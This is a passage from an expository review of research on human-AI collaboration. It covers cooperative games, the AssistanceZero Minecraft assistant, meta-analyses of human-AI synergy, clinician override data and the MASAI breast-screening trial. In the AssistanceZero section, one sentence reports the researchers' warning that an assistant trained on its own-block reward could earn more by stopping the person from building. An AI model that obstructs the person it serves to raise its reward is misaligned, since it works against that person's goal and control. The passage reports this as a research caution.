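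In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) designed a game to study this gap. A person and an AI agent each steer a marker around a circular field and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The stated goal is the highest possible team score. One version had at most five targets on the field at a time and the other had at most 15, so the partners got in each other's way more often in the first.

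Each of the 287 participants met two of five agents in each version and chose the one they preferred. All five agents used the same planning program, with different restrictions.

| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its own best route and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
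| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent caught the most points itself and left its human partners with the fewest. With few targets available, it also produced the highest team score, with Omit close behind. With many targets, Omit's team score was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. People therefore gave up very little team score by choosing Omit over Ignorant. When they had to choose between the two, 82 per cent chose Omit in the version with few targets and 71 per cent in the version with many.

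Mayer and colleagues then looked for what predicted people's choices. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect. People preferred agents whose scores were close to theirs, and they minded being behind the agent more than being ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing. Points and other measures of play predicted 62 per cent of choices, while questionnaire answers predicted more than 80 per cent. This difference is unsurprising, because people filled in the questionnaire just before they chose.

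Games are useful for these experiments because they give everyone the same official goal, but many participants also seem to have wanted something useful to do. One said that the agent felt like a teammate because it would get out of the way and let her take a target. An experimenter can treat this preference as a bias, since the rules define success as team points. But a ward manager who dislikes an agent that rewrites the whole rota without her might reasonably say that taking part is one of her goals.

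How much people like an agent is also weak evidence of what it pursues. When targets were scarce, people most liked the Bottom-Feeder, which ranked targets in the reverse of the team's order. They liked it because it left the valuable targets to them.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

In Overcooked and the target game, the designers could program the scoring rule into the machine. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues removed that advantage in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their game has a person build a particular house in a small version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. She sees the house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and her actions but not the blueprint, and the two can't send each other messages. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

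Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10^400. The world measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, including air. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The assistant needs very little information to dig out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but adding the final decorations requires knowing exactly what she wants.

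#### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but it did not help when the house was hidden. A simulated person working alone finished 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 actions. With a PPO assistant, the person finished 71.6 per cent with 203 actions, and the assistant's net contribution was zero.

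Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO had to learn to guess the goal and to act on that guess at the same time, from a very noisy reward signal. The signal is noisy because the reward depends partly on what the person does, and because even a sensible guess is often wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are mistakes, so it learns to place almost none.

Laidlaw and colleagues then changed the training to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, and added an incentive for placing correct ones. The best version built 7.2 per cent of the house. But an assistant with that reward no longer shares the person's objective. They warn that it could earn more reward by stopping her from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

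#### Four outputs and a search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules for winning and what each move will lead to, but an assistant knows neither the goal nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

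- A policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- An estimate of the reward still to come.
- A belief about the goal, which gives the probability of each type of block at each position.
- A prediction of the person's next action.

The method uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. Each simulation works as follows:

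1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far, that the policy recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a likely action for the person from the network's prediction and works out what the world would look like.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the belief about the goal.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. The network estimates how good that situation is, and the search uses this estimate to update the value of every action that led there.

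Suppose the assistant believes there is a 70 per cent probability that an empty position should contain wood. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability were only 40 per cent, the expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the person's actions made the goal clearer.

After many simulations, the search favours the actions it explored most. Training adjusts the policy towards the search's choices. It also corrects the belief about the blueprint and the prediction of the person's actions by comparing them with the real ones. With the same simulated person as before, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. Together the pair finished 79.8 per cent of it, and the simulated person needed only 158 actions. The trained policy did just as well without any search during the game, so the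 benefit of search came during training.

#### The choice of human model

All of this depends on how the simulated person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two maximised the reward. Three learned to imitate real players from recordings of five people in 18 games, half of them played with an expert human assistant and half without. The other three used piKL, a method that combines this imitation with tree search, to act like people but make fewer aimless mistakes. The table shows the two reward-maximising models, the best model of each other kind, and real people.

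| Human model | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far faster than any person but predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it finished less of the house than people did. The piKL model predicted actions nearly as well and built at about a human pace. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with all eight human models, those trained with piKL models generally did best and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst. An assistant trained only with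 perfect builders is badly prepared for an ordinary one, much as Carroll and colleagues had found in the kitchen game.

#### Results with people

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. They trained the first to predict what a builder would do next, then trained it further to imitate the expert human assistant, producing the second. The simulated person, now based on piKL, needed 245 actions to finish about 90 per cent of the house alone, and 241 with the imitation-trained assistant. With AssistanceZero, she needed 179, which is 27 per cent fewer than alone, and the pair finished slightly more of the house.

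Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

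The assistant's responses to corrections impressed participants. If it had built the walls too high and the participant removed a block or two from the top, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which follows from treating the participant's action as evidence about the goal, as the theory of assistance games recommends.

The ratings of 3.1 and 1.7 don't show how assistance games would compare with the methods behind current products. The imitation-trained assistant learned to help from only nine recorded games, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out reinforcement learning from human feedback because they saw no sensible way for raters to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. They suggest testing the comparison by having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant had completed it.

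### Finding the optimum from actions alone

AssistanceZero needs a human model and a very large amount of simulated practice. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) presents a helper that uses neither and never tries to work out the person's objective. It sees only the person's actions, not how good the results were. One possible use is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports a person's legs. The wearer adjusts their walk to save energy, and the device can sense their movements but not how much energy they are using.

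Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, had tested an earlier version of the idea. A participant moved a mouse to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. The circle's size was given by (*h*² + *m*²)/2, where *h* was her position and *m* was a number chosen by the machine. The circle was smallest when both were zero, but the machine had no access to the formula or to the circle's size.

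Suppose the machine's first guess is that the best values are *h* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.6. Each round has two trials:

- In one trial, the machine keeps *m* at 0.6. The participant finds that the circle is smallest at *h* = 0, and the machine takes 0 as its new guess for *h*.
- In the other trial, the machine links its number to her position, using *m* = 0.6 + (*h* − 0.2). Moving the mouse now changes both numbers. The smallest circle she can make is at *h* = −0.2, where *m* is 0.2, and the machine takes 0.2 as its new guess for *m*.

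The guess for *m* falls to 0.1 in the next round, 0.05 in the one after that, and so on. By linking its action to hers, the machine lets her steer it towards what she wants, though she may not realise it.

In the main experiment, 80 people each played ten rounds. The machine started from one of eight wrong guesses, each tested with ten people. Its guesses quickly approached the right values from all eight and closely followed the theoretical prediction. The method also worked in three variations, each with 20 people, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Participants had to pass attention checks by getting close to the smallest possible circle, and the experimenters excluded anyone who failed five times. The result therefore applies to people who are able and willing to minimise the circle.

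The 2026 paper extends the method to a wider class of objectives. Isa's poster for *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* again reports an experiment with 80 people, ten for each starting point, and another in which the helper and a learning program balance a pole on a cart. In each round, the helper picks one of several ways to link its action to its partner's, then keeps to it while the partner adjusts. The proof requires three conditions:

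- The cost changes smoothly as the two actions change.
- The cost satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), where f is the cost, f* is its lowest value, ∇f is its slope and μ is a positive constant. This means that the slope is zero only where the cost is at its lowest, so the pair can't get stuck at a false minimum.
- The links that the helper tries must be suitably aligned with directions that reduce the cost.

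Under these conditions, the expected excess cost after *k* rounds is at most ρᵏ times the initial excess, where ρ is between 0 and 1, plus a constant that reflects how erratically the partner responds. If ρ were 0.8, ten rounds would remove about 89 per cent of the excess, apart from the constant. A stronger link between the two actions speeds up learning but magnifies the partner's errors.

A circle on a screen meets these conditions, and walking might come close. A hospital rota almost certainly doesn't, because shifts can't change smoothly, and even when no single swap would improve the rota, rearranging the whole week might make it much better. The method also needs the person to keep responding. If she gets tired and stops moving the mouse, the machine will treat her last position as her choice.

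### A company's test of current language models

The agents in these experiments were programs built for a single game. On 10 November 2026, the company Skillprint published results for general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a game where players connected by a virtual rope have to climb, jump and solve puzzles together. Skillprint (2026) reported that teams of people won 84 per cent of their games and teams of AI models won 14 per cent. It also reported that teams of two people and one AI agent did better when a person directed the strategy than when the agent did.

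These are the company's own figures, from a press release for an evaluation service it sells. The 84 per cent represents 21 wins in only 25 games. If the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65 to 94 per cent. Even the low end is far above the 14 per cent, which comes from 800 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the models may have lost because they were bad at timing jumps, and the release doesn't separate that from poor teamwork.

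The 128 games that people and AI models played together are the most relevant, but the press release gives no win rate for them. It reports only that people in mixed teams waited longer, communicated more and fell more often than people in all-human teams.

### What a fixed goal leaves out

A game with an assigned goal cannot show whether a machine would help someone who is still deciding what she wants. In the Minecraft experiment, the player had a blueprint to follow, so she didn't have to decide what to build. Someone building her own house might decide as the walls go up that she wants a bigger window, and the assistant's earlier evidence about her goal would then be out of date. Every block in the blueprint was also equally important, so a missing front door mattered no more than a missing piece of roof.

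These games also have no third parties who are affected by the result, and the players can start again if it goes wrong. On the ward, an agent that coordinated well with the manager could help her produce an unfair rota faster, and a score like the ones used in these games would not measure the effect on the nurses.

Isa and colleagues acknowledge that a key limitation of their 2025 experiment is that they assigned participants a goal. Letting people pursue their own goals would be more realistic, but the results would be much harder to judge. The researchers want to try the method on assisted walking, where people's energy use can be estimated by measuring their breathing. They would also like to use it with robots that help people in other ways, but there the person's goal is unknown, so they would have no correct answer to compare the result with.

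## Experiments on decisions and ideas produced jointly

In most laboratory studies of human-AI collaboration, the partners make a decision or create something together without having to coordinate their movements. In some, an AI system gives an answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the person decides whether to accept it. In others, a person and a language model invent or write something together. Researchers can usually also test each partner alone, so they can measure augmentation and synergy directly.

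### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the person and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary (their standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points and the pair averages 2.3 points less than the better partner does alone, g is −0.23, which was the average across all the experiments.

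| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

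The AI systems therefore augmented people but produced no synergy on average. If only the measured scores mattered, it would have been better to leave the task to the stronger partner. The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed the pair beating the person working alone. They found no such sign for synergy.

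The average poorly predicts any particular case, because almost all the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The interval for creation tasks includes zero, so these experiments do not establish synergy there, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

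Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between partners than decision-making does. For a good picture, a person may supply the idea and a machine can fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, both partners made the whole decision and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments gave each partner its own part of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether this arrangement works better.

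The search ended in June 2023, so the average does not measure how people work with current language models. Newer systems would not necessarily improve it. Combining people and AI did the most harm on tasks where AI alone outperformed people alone, and more tasks are likely to fall into that group as AI improves.

### A hundred decisions

A pair can do worse than its better member. For example, suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 scans show a fracture. Both are right about 74 scans, only the AI is right about 16, only the doctor is right about 6, and both are wrong about 4. Alone, the AI is right about 90 scans and the doctor about 80.

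The doctor and the AI disagree about 22 scans. Suppose she sides with the AI in three quarters of these disagreements, whoever is right. On average, she then accepts 12 of the AI's 16 correct answers and keeps 1.5 of her own 6. With the 74 scans they both get right, her score is 74 + 12 + 1.5 = 87.5, which is 7.5 points better than she would do alone and 2.5 points worse than the AI alone.

Changing how often she trusts the AI cannot solve this. If she sides with it in a fraction *q* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she scores 74 + 16*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 80 + 10*q*, which never exceeds 90. To beat the AI, she has to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. For example, if she kept 5 of her 6 correct answers and wrongly rejected only 2 of the AI's 16, she would score 74 + 14 + 5 = 93, compared with 96 for perfect judgement.

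As the AI improves, the doctor must get better at telling when her own answer is right if she is to add anything. The AI is right in 16 disagreements and she is right in 6, so she must be more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as likely to stand by her answer when it is right as when it is wrong. If a new version of the AI scores 95, and only the AI is right about 18 scans and only the doctor about 3, the required ratio rises to 6.

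Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People would have got the same result by following the AI in about 78 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random. In another experiment, people identified birds. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Choosing at random when to follow the AI could not produce that score, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was right.

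Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and do as well as they would alone, so they need only a few good corrections from it to do better than either would alone. Someone who is worse than the AI has to give up their own answer in most disagreements just to match it.

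### When overriding the AI pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this arithmetic into a general condition. Assume that when both partners give the same answer, the person keeps it. The pair's answers then differ from the AI's only when she overrides it, so

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases she rightly overrides − share she wrongly overrides.

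If the AI is the better partner, there is synergy exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. If the person is the better partner, there is synergy exactly when her switches from her own answer to the AI's are right more often than wrong. The doctor who sided with the AI in three quarters of disagreements overrode it 5.5 times on average and was right in only 1.5 of those cases.

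Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to data from seven clinical tasks. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used a simulated AI system.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
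| Gut bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared in all three tasks where the clinicians were better than the AI, and in none of the first four, where the AI was better. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

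Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that people overruled the AI too often. In the knee study, clinicians rejected a correct diagnosis from the AI 238 times and gave up their own correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, so they would have scored higher if they had overruled it less often. The imbalance runs in the same direction in all four failures.

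The X-ray study contradicted the assumption that people keep an answer both partners share. Doctors changed such an answer 26 times, and 16 of these changes were for the worse. The pair still scored nine percentage points higher than the doctors alone because, when the two disagreed, doctors switched to the AI's answer correctly 38 times and incorrectly only 5 times.

#### Impossibility results

Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng and colleagues that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers depends only on each partner's overall accuracy. The doctor with a fixed rate of trust is a simple case. She knows that the AI is usually better, but she relies on it to the same degree for every scan.

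Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that even a rule that uses both partners' confidence in each case will fail if their mistakes overlap too much. If a doctor and an AI system learned from the same kinds of scan, they may struggle with the same ones. When they disagree, both are likely to be guessing, so their confidence is little help in telling who is right. In data on image recognition, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 per cent for pairs whose overlap was below the paper's limit and no significant gain for pairs above it.

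The general idea is plausible, but there is reason to be cautious about the stated limit. Guo and colleagues say that for two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.8. Their formula gives a limit of 3.2 for the same case, although no correlation can exceed 1. They also only sketch their proofs. The result covers only rules that combine finished answers, whereas two partners who discuss a case might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

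### Learning when to trust the AI

A doctor who finds out after each scan whether the AI was right can learn where it tends to fail, but most participants in these experiments had no such chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Participants were told the correct answers in only 10 of the 74 papers.

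The average effect relative to the better partner was −0.17 without this feedback and 0.12 with it. The evidence for a difference is tentative, with an estimate of 0.34 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference overall, but that average mixes two situations:

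- With explanations and feedback, the average effect was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. This rests on only 24 effect sizes.
- With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. This rests on 148.

A likely reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one. Unless people later learn the correct answer, they can't work out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, and can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds.

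None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and not to others, so the ten papers with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each factor from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They agree that only an experiment that varies feedback could establish whether feedback itself causes the effect.

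They also point out that most studies report a single average for the whole session, which would hide any improvement. In three studies with data on each decision, participants gradually came to follow an AI that outperformed them, if they had useful signals to learn from.

A ward manager would seldom get the clear, immediate feedback that people get in an experiment. If the rota agent advises her to give a nurse four nights in a row, she may not find out for months whether that contributed to a resignation, and she will never see what would have happened otherwise. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder, so their more hopeful reading of the evidence may not apply to decisions like hers.

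### Ordering stock with a language model

A recent experiment found synergy, unlike the average study. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom played a manager ordering stock of a single product. Each item sold earned a profit, and each item left over incurred a storage charge. Demand could change without warning, and deliveries could arrive late or not at all.

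Players could get advice from a standard ordering algorithm, which estimates future demand from past sales, and from a language model that had seen the algorithm's recommendation. Each player was due to play three games with a different arrangement in each. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with nothing left over.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.376 |
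| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues measured synergy against the better of the person's and the language model's average scores in each game. This baseline averaged 0.484, and people who worked with the language model did about 10 per cent better. But the person "alone" still had the algorithm's advice, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person who already has a computer's help.

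The group's average can exceed both benchmarks even if no player did better than they or the AI could have done separately. For example, weak players might copy the language model while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues could not check for this directly because nobody played the same game both with and without the language model.

They proved that comparing the two groups still gives a minimum share of people who must have gained. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score no more than 0.5 if each were given the better of their own score and the AI's. If only 30 per cent score that low when they work with the AI, at least 40 per cent must have gained. In the three real games, this minimum was about 60, 30 and 36 per cent, with wide margins of error. The average gain per person was statistically clear in only one game, and in another the estimate was slightly negative.

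How players changed the language model's orders suggests where they helped. They reacted to sudden jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. In the game with unreliable deliveries, the algorithm kept counting lost orders as stock in transit. The language model sometimes accepted the algorithm's figures, and players responded by ordering more.

Several features of the game could explain why it went better than the average experiment. The person and the language model were almost equally good alone, so giving weight to either one's judgment carried little risk. Players could also adjust an order by any amount instead of choosing between two answers. They saw the language model's reasoning, then demand and their running score, the combination of explanation and feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. The experiment did not vary these features separately,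 so it cannot show which mattered.

Baek and colleagues varied when the person took part. When players only offered guidance every four periods, the score was no higher than the language model achieved without them. The researchers caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change this.

### Inventing ideas with an AI partner

Creative tasks have no single correct answer. Researchers often ask people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, then have raters score the ideas for originality. Using a brick to store heat would score higher than using it as a doorstop.

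*Creative or Uncreative Partner* compares human and AI partners on this test and on writing short stories. Of its 208 participants, 136 worked in human pairs and 72 worked with the language model GPT-4o. The partners took turns responding first. The AI's apparent advantage came mainly from writing more. People's own contributions were less creative with an AI partner than with a human one, and the AI did not make the joint ideas more original or more varied. Human pairs also worked together better over time.

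PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an earlier experiment that came to a similar conclusion. The experiment compared human pairs, people using Google and people using ChatGPT on four creative tasks, and the human pairs did best at coming up with original ideas.

*Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026) found little difference in originality between ideas people produced with another person and ideas they produced with GPT-4. In the pilot study, 62 students each had two four-minute chats, one with a person and one with GPT-4, to think of uses for a book, a fork or a tin can. Originality differed by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point.

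The results may differ because of how much the AI wrote. Hemmatian and colleagues told GPT-4 to give one idea at a time, in a single sentence and without preamble. This removed the wordiness that had made GPT-4o look better in the larger study, and it may also have left people more room to think. But the models, participants and scoring differed too, so this is only a guess.

In another session of the pilot, each student read a fixed list of ideas instead of chatting. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about pursuing their goals were more original with GPT-4 than with the list. Those who scored low were less original with a human partner than with the list. Students who admitted leaving the thinking to their human partner also tended to have less original ideas, but this pattern did not appear with GPT-4. These comparisons involve small groups, and Hemmatian and colleagues call them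 exploratory.

All three studies compare an AI partner with a human one. This differs from testing for synergy and is often less useful in practice, since a person may have no human partner available. A review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, cites evidence that people had more creative ideas with ChatGPT than when they worked unaided or searched the web. It also cites evidence that generative AI makes individuals more creative but a group's ideas more alike. Each writer could therefore be pleased with the help while an editor who receives all their stories finds them repetitive, so whether the AI helped depends on whose objective it is judged by.

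The studies the review discusses did not directly test how to divide the work, for instance by comparing an AI that proposes ideas for a person to judge with one that shares both jobs equally. Most were also short, and a four-minute chat gives partners little time to develop common ground. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* quotes researchers who complain that earlier work looked at a single collaboration on a single-round task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also no longer leading models.

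### What the score counts

A pair can achieve synergy and still be a bad choice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual test measures only whether the pair made fewer errors than either partner, not who suffers from those errors. Suppose the 100 scans come from two groups of 50 patients, and the AI alone is right about 45 in each. If the doctor and the AI together are right about all 50 in the first group but only 43 in the second, the total rises from 90 to 93 while the second group gets worse care.

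The test also doesn't account for effort. If the doctor spends five minutes on each scan, those three extra correct answers take her more than eight hours. That might be worthwhile for catching a cancer that would otherwise be missed, but wasteful for sorting holiday photographs. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the size of the gain along with the time and training it required.

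A pair can also fail the test and still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may prevent rare but very serious mistakes. Her involvement would lower a score that weights all errors equally.

These measures all depend on a standard that the researchers chose. The researchers knew which scans showed a fracture and told players that the aim was profit, so they could safely count it as a mistake when a participant rejected the AI's correct answer. But on the ward, the rota agent's score is only a proxy for what the manager wants. If she replaces rota A with rota B, the company's points fall from 336 to 318, and an experimenter who used those points would record that she had wrongly overridden the agent and that the pair did worse than the AI alone.

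## Field trials in workplaces and clinics

In a workplace, someone other than the researcher usually sets the standard for success, such as a health service, an employer or the workers. Field trials can therefore test whether people and machines achieve a goal that matters outside the experiment. But researchers still have to measure something, and their measure may be a proxy for that goal.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

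Sweden offers women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram, or breast X-ray, every eighteen months to two years. The screening programme aims to find dangerous cancers early without alarming too many healthy women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a workflow in which an AI system helped determine how many radiologists should read each one.

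Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the work was divided:

1. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
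3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.
4. For the riskiest 1 per cent, the instructions were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist always made the final decision, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two.

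Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two workflows after their mammograms. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which workflow each woman was in. The radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they could not choose the workflow they preferred.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
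|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Hernström and colleagues report that AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The number of healthy women recalled hardly changed.

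False positives stayed low because radiologists overruled most of the system's warnings. About 3,800 women received the top score, and recalling all of them would have caused well over 3,000 false alarms. Even in the group with the very highest scores, radiologists recalled only 39 per cent.

### Why interval cancers are a strong measure

The number of cancers found is an imperfect measure of how well screening works. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the women who have them. Finding one raises the detection rate but may lead to unnecessary treatment.

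The trial's main measure was instead the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Screening reduces this rate only by catching cancers that would otherwise have come to light within that period, so finding more harmless tumours does not lower it. The rate is also based on later diagnoses, so it does not depend on how the AI system or the radiologist judged the original image. It is still a proxy for the ultimate goal of preventing deaths and suffering, but a much closer one than the number of detections.

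Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI support. The rates imply about 82 cases with AI support and 93 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial did not show that AI support lowers the rate. It was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was more than 20 per cent worse, and it ruled that out. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients, but this result does not show an improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly described the fall as non-significant.

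Sensitivity (the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found) did improve significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. But it has the same weakness as the detection rate. If AI-supported screening had found the same 338 cancers but prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4 per cent.

Most of the extra cancers that AI-supported screening found were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of lowest-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. These findings are somewhat reassuring. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.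 Later screening rounds should help to show how many there were of each.

The benefit may also have grown during the trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system as they saw the test results of women they had recalled. That would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that people seem to do better with AI when they get feedback, although chance could also explain the change.

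Because the trial assigned women at random, it supports a causal claim about the workflow as a whole. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) points out that this is not the same as showing synergy. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting examinations by risk from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It took place in one country, with one company's software and an already low recall rate, so other screening programmes might see different results.

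### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

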